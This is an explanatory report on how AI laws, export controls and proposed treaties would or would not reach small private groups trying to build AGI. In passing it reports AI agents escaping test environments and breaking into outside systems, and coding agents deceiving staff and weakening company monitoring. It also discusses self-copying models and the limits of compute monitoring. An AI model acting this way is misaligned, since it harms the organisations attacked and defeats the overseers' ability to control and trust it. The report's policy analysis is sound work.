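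A regulator might want a list of such projects, including the ones without famous founders. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American think tank, made two. The first, in 2017, had 45 projects, and the second, in 2020, had the 72 that Fitzgerald and her co-authors describe. The field hardly grew between the two lists, since the first missed 24 projects that were active in 2017 and would have had 69 if it had included them. About a dozen of the original 45 were missing from the second list.

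Nobody seems to have published a comparable survey since. Epoch AI and others now keep detailed records of large models, chips and data centres. These are useful for tracking the companies but would miss a group with ten H100s. The old surveys could include such a group if it said publicly that it was trying to build AGI.

The researchers who worry Byrnes often don't say that, and may not believe it. He compares the future dangerous method, a year or two before it works, to probabilistic programming today. Probabilistic programming is a way of writing programs that reason about uncertainty. It beats other methods on a few benchmarks, has some commercial uses and some enthusiasts, and almost nobody else has heard of it. Since the researchers mostly publish their work, a government could read all of it. But dozens of other small fields fit the same description, and nearly all of them will probably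 never lead to AGI.

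## Which developers do today's laws and monitors see?

None of the main AI laws in force in December 2026 requires a small private group to tell anyone that it is trying to build AGI. Most of their duties apply only to developers who use a very large amount of compute, offer a model to the public or have high revenues, so they don't cover a small group that trains on its own sixteen H100s and releases nothing.

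### Placing a model on the European market

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the lowest compute threshold of the laws discussed here. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and therefore to pose a systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider must also test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

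The sixteen chips would take about fifty years to reach the threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP. Even Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, is below the threshold if Epoch AI's estimate of $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP is right. The Commission can designate a model with less compute as a systemic risk, using criteria such as its benchmark results and number of users, but only if it knows the model exists.

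The duties on general-purpose models also depend on somebody placing the model on the EU market. The Act defines this as supplying it for the first time "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. Several exclusions narrow the Act further:

- Article 2(6) excludes models that people develop and use only for scientific research and development.
- Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.
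- Article 2(10) frees individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties of users. It doesn't mention people who build AI, so a hobbyist developer has to rely on the other exclusions.
- Article 53(2) frees providers of open-source models from some of the paperwork if they publish the weights and describe the design. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

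It is less clear how EU rules treat a hobbyist who puts weights online for free. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models list uploading a model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market. But the Commission's general guide to EU product rules says occasional supplies by hobbyists don't normally count as commercial. A volunteer collective that published a new model every few months would fall somewhere between an occasional hobbyist and a commercial supplier.

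A small group that sells a model in Europe does have duties. EU guidelines treat a model that generates text as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP, an amount sixteen H100s could perform in about six months. The group would have to document the model, give information to companies that build on it, and meet the requirements on copyright and training data, but these duties don't include checking whether the model is dangerous.

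The guidelines also cover people who modify somebody else's model. As a rule of thumb, they become the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Kimi K2.5 that would be about $1.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, or almost ten years on sixteen chips. Smaller modifications can still improve a model a lot. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek needed only about a fifth of V3's training compute to turn it into the much better R1, so an outsider who had done the same work would not have counted as the provider of a new model.

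### Whether the Act covers a company's own tests

A dispute about the largest developers now centres on the exclusion for research and testing. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. According to The Next Web in October, the Commission had already asked both companies how they contain and test their models, and some lawyers argue that the research exclusion means the law does not cover such tests.

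The Act's wording offers some support to both sides. Article 2(8) clearly excludes testing before release. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. An agent that was supposed to stay in a simulation and reached the internet by mistake doesn't fit that definition well. But Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to deal with risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. The exemption is also harder to claim for a model that is already on sale.

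If the Commission wins this argument, it will have more power over companies with models on the European market. A private group that has never marketed a model would still have no duties as the provider of a general-purpose model, even if its agent did the same thing. The police could investigate the break-in, because laws against hacking apply to everyone, but only after the harm was done, and they would need to trace the agent to its owner.

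### Compute and revenue tests in American states

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 (Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025). In his veto message, he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, also covers only very large models.

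The law sets a compute test and a revenue test. A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting its affiliates. $10^{26}$ operations cost about $210 million at $3 per chip-hour, so the compute test alone excludes nearly everyone without a rich backer.

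*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA's database of AI laws, requires all frontier developers to publish a short report when they deploy a new model, with details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. They must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger. Only large frontier developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, also apply only to large frontier developers.

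A well-funded start-up can therefore have duties without facing any of these fines. If Sutskever's SSI trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP and kept it private, it would have to report critical incidents but would not need a deployment report, because "deploy" means making the model available to a third party. If SSI failed to report a critical incident, the state attorney general could not seek a penalty under this law.

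The threshold counts compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run. A hobbyist who slightly modifies an enormous open model probably still isn't a frontier developer, because the definition refers to computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use".

OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its coding agents had tried to deceive staff and weaken the company's monitoring. SB 53 counts this kind of deception as a critical safety incident if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A group whose model is below the threshold would have no duty to report the same behavior. Members of the public can also report incidents to the state, but the definition of an incident covers only frontier models. The law protects whistleblowers among employees who manage these risks, but a group of five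 friends has no such employees.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the legislature amended it in March to use California's two tests. Developers will have 72 hours to report incidents, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will enforce the law. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and the office will publish a list of those that have filed. This list is the closest any American law comes to a public register of AI developers, but it leaves out anyone with revenue below $500 million.

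An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have covered somewhat smaller developers. It included certain models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, if the compute for the small model cost more than $5 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law uses California's definition instead. Even the earlier version would not have covered the sixteen-chip group, which spends about $420,000 a year on compute.

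In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law. Its law requires large AI companies to have plans for reducing risks and to undergo annual independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). Congress could still override all three laws. A bipartisan draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) would suspend state AI rules for three years.

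### The missing federal law

From late 2023 to January 2025, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to notify the federal government of training runs above $10^{26}$ FLOP and share the results of their safety tests. Owners of computing clusters, including individuals, also had to report any cluster capable of at least $10^{20}$ operations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at top speed.

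One part of the order could have applied to a small company. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was only $10^{23}$ FLOP, which sixteen chips could pass within months. The drafters evidently thought a small model could be dangerous if it was trained on certain subjects. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

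The federal approach in 2026 is mostly voluntary. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that Trump signed an executive order in June that rules out compulsory licensing before release and invites frontier developers to work with federal agencies on security assessments. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the heads of the leading AI companies signed a safety accord with Trump on 29 September, while Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. On 16 October three agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. Nobody would know if a small group didn't follow these practices.

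Congress has not passed a binding law on frontier AI, though members have proposed several, including the FRONTIER Act. Democrats won both houses in November, and more than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres were a major factor in their vote. Even so, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is still unclear what Congress will do.

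Federal agencies have used older laws against the large companies instead. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in October for documents on their recent security incidents, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Consumer law has no compute threshold, so it also covers a small business that misleads its customers about safety, but not a group that has no customers to mislead.

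In June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting two of its models. This order also relied on an older power, which lets the department tell a company by letter that a particular export needs a licence. The department can act quickly this way against a developer of any size, but only if officials know which developer to write to.

Government testers have a similar limitation. AISI in Britain and CAISSI (formerly CAISI) in the United States test models that companies share with them or that anyone can download. They would notice a small group's model if the group published it and it was good enough to attract attention, but by then nobody could withdraw it.

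### China's public services and private research

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, have been in force since August 2023. They cover anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, with no compute or revenue threshold, which could include one person with a popular chatbot. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

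Article 2 of these measures exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The measures mostly regulate what the public will see, including whether it is politically acceptable. A company could train a model far more capable than any on the market, and the measures would not apply until it released the model to the public.

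China's rules on research ethics reach further into private work, at least on paper. The trial Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review, in force since December 2023, cover research that may create ethical risks to health, the environment or public order. Organisations that work in sensitive areas of AI must set up a review committee. Outside experts must also carry out a second review of some projects, including highly autonomous decision-making systems for uses that could endanger people's safety or health. Researchers who don't belong to an organisation are supposed to ask an organisation's committee to review their work.

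Unlike the EU and the American states, China has a rule that directly addresses the lone researcher, but it relies on the researcher to recognise the risk and apply for review. A university can refuse to fund a project that has no approval, but no one can withhold funding from a researcher who pays for their own chips.

### Chips and cloud services

Export controls are the main way the United States restricts who gets AI hardware. The newest rule, which the Commerce Department put into force on 19 November 2026, deals with companies that rent chips they aren't allowed to buy. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says the rule is meant to stop people from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

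A seller now needs a licence to export advanced AI chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to certain foreign companies. The rule covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Iran or North Korea. Compute counts as significant above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), at one data centre or across several linked to work as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

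A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the threshold corresponds to

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{989 \times 16} \approx 760 \text{ H100s}.$$

That many chips running for a year at 40 percent of their top speed would perform about $10^{25}$ FLOP, which is also the EU's threshold. The sixteen chips have about 2 percent of the TPP that the rule treats as significant.

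The customer's nationality matters more here than the number of chips. Data centres and chip exporters must check who owns or controls their customers, and in particular whether anyone in the listed countries does, but they don't have to ask what a customer is training. The new control on remote access would not apply to an American, French or Japanese group that rented a thousand H100s to build AGI, because none of those countries is under a US arms embargo. The rule's stated aim, quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), is to undermine the ability of companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models.

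The rule does cover some small buyers because of where they live. Sellers now generally need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, because chips sold there might end up in China. Sales to qualifying American-owned companies are exempt. A Brazilian hobbyist who orders a server with eight H100s might have to wait for the seller to get a licence, while one in Texas could buy the same server with no licence required.

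The rule also formally ended most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government had already decided not to enforce. The Diffusion Rule would have set up licensing for chips worldwide and for the weights of some advanced closed models. The change left no standing export control written specifically for model weights, although Commerce can still send letters to individual companies.

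The licensing records that Congress published in November are another sign that the controls are aimed at large sales to China. By May 2026 Commerce had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 to Tencent, though none had shipped by then. Members of Congress who are now pressing for stricter controls are complaining about sales like these. Officials who have trouble tracking hundreds of thousands of chips bound for known companies are unlikely to have much time for someone buying sixteen chips.

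Cloud companies know more about their customers than chip sellers do, because they bill customers every month and can see how many chips each one uses. But American law restricts what they may tell the government about a customer's data and records, with exceptions for emergencies that put lives at risk. In June, two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department but is not yet law. *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (IANS, 2026) quotes Moolenaar as saying that the bill would "require" companies to verify users' identities, but the article's own description of the bill mentions only voluntary reporting.

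The bill covers customers associated with US adversaries, and both sponsors presented it as a way to stop China from renting what it can't buy. It would not help a cloud provider worried about an American customer's attempt to build AGI.

### Why lawmakers left small developers out

Lawmakers mostly knew that they were exempting small developers. SB 53 states that its purpose is to alert the public to risks from the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also includes plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster to give more researchers access to chips. California's legislators seem to have regarded small developers mainly as people who need help.

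*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives the practical case for a high compute threshold. Regulators would prefer to target dangerous capabilities directly, but they often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained it. Compute is a rough substitute that everyone can estimate in advance. A high threshold lets regulators concentrate on a handful of companies and lets low-risk projects proceed without waiting for approval. Safety tests and paperwork cost very little compared with a frontier training run, but they could cost more than a five-person group's whole budget.

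There is also little evidence so far that small developers need regulating. The incidents that led to the FTC's subpoenas and the Commission's questions all involved large companies' models. But this is weaker evidence about small developers than it looks, because legal duties, journalists and future shareholders give large companies reasons to disclose incidents. If a hobbyist's agent broke into a website, the public might learn of the break-in without learning who or what was responsible.

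Research exemptions are useful. If every student had to register before training a model, universities would do less research, including research on safety, and regulators would receive thousands of reports about harmless projects and could easily miss one about a dangerous project.

Belfield says the case for thresholds assumes that compute will continue to drive progress and that frontier training will remain too expensive for any academic group, open-source project or start-up. He says there would be much less reason for his proposals if scaling laws failed, algorithms became significantly more efficient, or distributed training advanced. Algorithms have become more efficient since he wrote. If they become three times as efficient each year, a model that once took $10^{26}$ FLOP to train takes less than $10^{25}$ after about two years, so it falls outside the American laws and then below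 the threshold for the EU's presumption.

California's legislature anticipated part of this problem in SB 53. The law's findings state that models from smaller companies, or from developers behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and may need further legislation. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the law's definitions every year. But the law directs it to keep "frontier model" limited to models at the frontier and "large frontier developer" to well-resourced developers. Belfield likewise expects compute thresholds to rise over time so that they cover only a few systems.

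Raising the threshold makes sense if the danger comes from having a better model than everyone else. But if a model becomes dangerous at a fixed level of capability, the large companies will pass that level first, under supervision. As the threshold rises, the law will stop covering models at that level at about the time smaller developers learn to build them.

The table compares the rules for several kinds of developer. From January 2027, the rules under New York's RAISE Act will be close to those in the SB 53 column. The last column covers the control on rented chips but omits the licences that some countries need for any chip purchase.

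| Developer | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | China's generative AI measures | US rule on rented chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading American company that sells its models worldwide | Full duties, but its internal tests are in dispute | Full duties | Only for services to the public in mainland China | No |
| American start-up with a $10^{26}$ FLOP model, low revenue and no product | Few or none before it markets the model | Must report incidents, but faces no civil penalty under the law | No | No |
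| Small European firm that sells a modified open model | Usually light duties or none | No | Only for services to the public in mainland China | No |
| Volunteers who pool chips and publish a model the size of Covenant-72B | Light duties at most, depending on whether the work is commercial | No | Only if they offer a public service there | No |
| University laboratory that only does research | Excluded | Only above $10^{26}$ FLOP | No, but Chinese laboratories may need ethics review | Only if it counts as a company from a listed country and uses enough chips |
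| Private group with sixteen chips that releases nothing | No | No | No, but ethics review may apply in China | No |
| Chinese company that rents a thousand H100s in Malaysia | Only if it markets a model in the EU | Only above $10^{26}$ FLOP | Yes, if it serves the public in mainland China | Yes |

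## Could governments watch small developers, and at what price?

Governments could probably keep track of most of the world's AI chips, because only a handful of companies make them and large data centres are hard to hide. A group with sixteen chips is much harder to find, and somebody working out a new design on paper uses no hardware that an inspector could count. The smaller the developers that governments want to stop, the more governments would have to watch people as well as hardware.

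### A treaty against large training runs

One of the strictest plans comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit. Its researchers want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all cognitive tasks, until somebody knows how to build it safely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The researchers acknowledge that the political will for this doesn't exist yet.

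The treaty would limit the compute that developers may use in a training run:

- Up to $10^{22}$ FLOP, anybody could train a model without asking.
- Between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP, a developer would have to show inspectors the code and data, use only approved methods, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Above $10^{24}$ FLOP, training would be illegal.
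- For models that already existed when the treaty took effect, further training above $10^{23}$ FLOP would be illegal.

These limits are low. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took almost six times as much compute as the ban would allow, and the extra training that turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1 took about seven times the limit for existing models. Scher and colleagues set the limits low to leave room for better methods, and they point out that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

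The treaty would also ban clusters larger than the equivalent of sixteen H100s outside monitored facilities, whether the chips were in one place or joined by a fast connection. Sixteen H100s would therefore be the largest cluster a group could run unmonitored. The table shows how long that cluster would take to reach each limit. The last column assumes lower-precision arithmetic and higher chip utilization, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic.

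| Limit | What happens above it | Sixteen H100s at 40% of top speed | Sixteen H100s by the treaty's assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{22}$ FLOP | Training needs permission | 18 days | 7 days |
| $10^{23}$ FLOP | Further training of existing models is illegal | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| $10^{24}$ FLOP | All training is illegal | 5 years | 2 years |

At the slower rate, the chips perform about $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP in a year. That is a fifth of what the ban allows, but twice the limit for existing models and twenty times the threshold for needing permission. The hardware limit would make a banned run from scratch very slow, but it wouldn't enforce the two lower limits by itself. To enforce those, the authorities would depend on sales records, informants and ordinary investigation. Scher and colleagues think training on this scale probably poses little risk for now.

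Other plans would hardly affect small groups. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international control, four of which set compute thresholds. Aguirre's plan would ban training above $10^{27}$ FLOP and regulate it above $10^{25}$. Sixteen H100s would take about fifty years to reach the lower threshold. The plan would regulate clusters only from $10^{18}$ operations a second, or around a thousand H100s. Of the four, only MIRI's plan has limits that a group with sixteen chips could reach within a few years.

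### Finding the chips and checking their use

New chips are the easiest to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the lithography machines that print them, and two or three firms dominate the fast memory that AI chips need. Under the treaty, inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre. China is building its own supply chain, so tracking would work much better with China's cooperation.

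Chips that people already own are harder to deal with. Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit and bring it into a declared facility. Large data centres could mostly stay where they are, under private ownership, but a firm with forty chips might have to move them into somebody else's building and use them remotely. According to Scher and colleagues, a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find, and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and think detection may become quite difficult below 100. They set the limit at sixteen partly because a lower one would be even less practical, though they say it might have to fall to eight.

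Once the chips are in a known place, inspectors have to check how the chips are being used. The treaty would let people keep running existing models, so inspectors would need to tell inference from training. The coalition could station inspectors at each site, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at commercial nuclear power plants. Inspectors could also measure power use and network traffic, or repeat a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. If none of this gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

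Better technology could make this less intrusive, but much of it doesn't exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates twenty mechanisms for monitoring or restricting chips by how close they are to working. In general, the mechanisms that a treaty needs most are the least mature. Cloud companies already keep billing records that show who used how many chips and for how long. Meters built into the chips would be far more useful for a treaty, but they need 18 months to 4 years of development and another 4 years to spread widely.

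Software can already distinguish AI training from other computing work with 95 percent accuracy, using signals such as power use and memory traffic, but only when the customer isn't trying to hide anything. If inspectors checked 10,000 innocent clusters and the software wrongly flagged 5 percent of them, they would have 500 false alarms to investigate. Power use alone is a less reliable signal, because climate simulations and other scientific work also keep chips busy for weeks.

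### Limiting what people may study

A limit on compute gets weaker as methods improve. Scher and colleagues use the common estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. To give the same protection, the limit of sixteen H100s would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. At the slower rate of 1.5-fold a year, which fits past progress in small training runs, it would take almost seven years to fall below one.

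The treaty would therefore restrict research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as decentralised training and the design of more efficient AI chips. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would stay legal. For the most sensitive topics, the treaty would ban funding, teaching and publishing as well as the research itself.

To enforce this, governments would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, so keeping in touch with most of them seems possible. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions know the technical basics of AI. Byrnes worries about researchers who look for brain-like designs on small machines, and most of these would be in the larger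 groups. Scher and colleagues want to be able to restrict brain-inspired AI too, but they concede that such a project might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware.

The United States has tried something similar. Since 1946, its law has treated information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. In 1979 the government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the law was constitutional. Until 1996, the United States also controlled the export of encryption software as a weapon. Online shopping now relies on encryption, which shows how much society could lose by restricting research.

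### Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists

Some supporters of tighter control would let AI research continue. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose letting states compete while keeping the most dangerous capabilities from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. The three expect great powers to deter one another from reckless projects by threatening sabotage. Such threats wouldn't deter terrorists, who are less predictable, so governments would have to limit what terrorists can get.

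Their plan has three parts. Compute security means treating advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names the buyer, officials would visit to check that the buyer still had the chips, and the chips could report their location. Information security means protecting model weights and research ideas from theft and leaks. AI security means building safeguards into models and checking the identity of customers who want access to risky abilities, such as virologists studying dangerous pathogens.

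Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to protect model weights from terrorists and from employees who would leak them on principle, but they think security against a superpower's spies is implausible. More than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and removing them would drive that talent abroad. Hendrycks and colleagues also want an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

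Much of this is better suited to stopping smuggling between countries than to finding a small group at home. A chip that measures signal delays can be located to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is enough to show that it has left Singapore for China, but would not show that a buyer in Texas had started to train a general AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that limiting chips limits capability, because compute and benchmark results are over 95 percent correlated. That correlation holds across models of very different sizes, but Mertens and colleagues found that among small models, developers differ enormously in how much capability they get from the same compute.

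The plan includes one measure that could affect a small developer who never bought a suspicious number of chips. If somebody used an AI system to cause great harm, the law would presume that the system's developer was partly responsible. That might make a start-up more careful, but it would do little to deter a group with no money to lose.

### A ban in Congress

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law that would apply to developers of every size. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy a superintelligent system. It defines such a system as one whose abilities "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or one that could easily be modified to reach that level. The definition also covers a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of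 humanity.

Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the ban as covering AI that "exceeds" human cognition. The sponsors' wording also covers AI that only matches it, which is what most researchers mean by AGI, so building AGI in a garage would be a federal crime.

The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Read literally, the ban could cover existing models, since OpenAI reported in October that its coding agents had tried to deceive staff. Other advanced development would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Firms would then have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie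 Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

Such a law would close one gap, because none of the main laws in force requires a private group with sixteen chips to report anything. But officials would still have to find out that the group existed. The threat of prison would probably deter a start-up that planned to sell its system, while a careless hobbyist might not realise the law applied to an experiment at home.

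Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats have since won both houses, but the bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors would have to introduce it again. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but told Roll Call that it wanted "a more measured approach".

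### How governments could lose the option

Barnett, who helped draft the MIRI treaty, asks in *The Closing Window* whether governments could still restrain AI if they later decided to. He lists fifteen developments, in four groups, that would make this harder, and judges how reversible each one is.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Owners defeating the monitoring of their chips |
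| Training thresholds | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI, or models that gain ability by running for longer | Decentralised training; failure of research limits | |
| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can spread by itself | | |
| Politics | | Society's dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Company lobbying; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

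Barnett judges five of the fifteen almost impossible to reverse, and all five involve knowledge or software. Governments can recall chips or repeal a bad law, but they can't make people forget a method or prove that every copy of a file is gone. He puts none of the political obstacles in this worst category, although political will is what his plan most obviously lacks today.

The developments also reinforce one another. Better algorithms matter more if there are many untracked chips to run them on, and a model that can do AI research would make any limit on human researchers less effective. Barnett expects no clear sign that governments have reached a point of no return, so he wants them to act early. They could keep chip production concentrated, require new chips to report their location, and limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, who would rent computing from large data centres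 instead. These measures would make it possible to halt AI development later, though they would not halt it themselves.

### Why running a model is harder to control than training it

Barnett calls a model catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, could substantially help to build another model that could cause one, or could do either after some modification. His plan depends on preventing anyone from training such a model. Governments can find the 10,000 or more chips that a frontier training run needs, but the finished model runs on only a few chips.

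Even an honest developer that deleted its model couldn't prove to a rival government that no copies remained, because training spreads copies of the weights over many chips and saves earlier versions. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor the developer's computers indefinitely. They would need either to recognise dangerous work, such as weapons design, among millions of ordinary tasks, or to confirm that the chips ran only approved models.

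If the developer had published the weights, governments would have to watch every cluster able to run them. The sixteen H100s that the treaty leaves unmonitored are enough to run an open model as large as Amazon's Ergo. Barnett thinks it could become effectively impossible to stop people from using a dangerous model of that size.

A model that could rent servers and copy itself without human help would be harder still to stop. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers shutting down the internet, or setting off electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere to disable electronics on the ground. Even these measures might fail, and they would do enormous damage.

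The treaty puts few limits on inference because its drafters thought in August 2025 that existing models couldn't do much to help create superintelligence. That is less certain now, since METR's October assessment suggested that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic. By Barnett's definition, a model that substantially speeds up work on a dangerous successor is itself dangerous. If some current models meet that definition, limits on training alone would come too late.

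### Where control of compute stops working

Even the people who propose these controls say the controls would eventually fail if AI methods kept improving. Barnett thinks compute-based control would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Scher and colleagues write that ordinary computers would be dangerous in that case, that governments might not be able to monitor them, and that it is "certainly not morally desirable to do so".

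When that would happen depends mainly on the pace of algorithmic progress. One RTX 4090, running for a year at 40 percent of its top speed, performs about $10^{21}$ FLOP. Suppose, for illustration, that training a dangerous model with today's methods takes $10^{27}$ FLOP, a million times as much. If better algorithms cut the compute needed threefold each year, a single card could do the training in a year-long run in less than 13 years from now. With a tenfold annual cut, this would take six years, and with a 1.5-fold cut, about 34. Successful limits on research would delay this, which is why the treaty's drafters consider them necessary.

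A new design could end compute control much sooner. Byrnes expects researchers to train the first brain-like superintelligence on about ten H100s in a couple of weeks. At 40 percent of the chips' top speed, that is roughly $5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, half the amount that would need permission under the treaty. Nobody would have to declare a cluster that small. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would fail if such a design succeeded. Only the limits on research would apply, and Byrnes doubts that such limits could work.

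### Watching people instead of chips

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* considers what governments could do if a dangerous technology required no rare ingredients. In his example of easily made nuclear weapons, the police would have to stop every attempt before it succeeded, because punishment wouldn't deter people who were willing to die. He concludes that such a civilisation would need extremely effective preventive policing, which would probably mean watching everyone all the time.

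Bostrom describes one surveillance system, a "high-tech panopticon", in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted recordings to a computer system. AI examines the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can speak to the wearer or send a response team. The system blurs intimate images and hides identities unless an investigation needs them. Bostrom calculates that if this cost $140 per person per year, governments could monitor the whole world for less than 1 percent of world GDP.

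The name "freedom tag" is ironic, and Bostrom has serious doubts about the idea. A government could use the same system to suppress opposition, perhaps permanently. He warns that building the machinery for "turnkey totalitarianism" creates a risk even if nobody intends to use it that way. To reduce that risk, several independent bodies might have to agree before anyone could see a recording. He treats the danger of a black-ball technology as one reason in favour of such powers, but doesn't claim that it outweighs all the reasons against them.

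He also mentions milder measures for particular technologies. For example, laboratories could order DNA from a few closely supervised suppliers instead of making it on their own machines. Barnett's proposal to move small chip buyers to the cloud follows the same reasoning.

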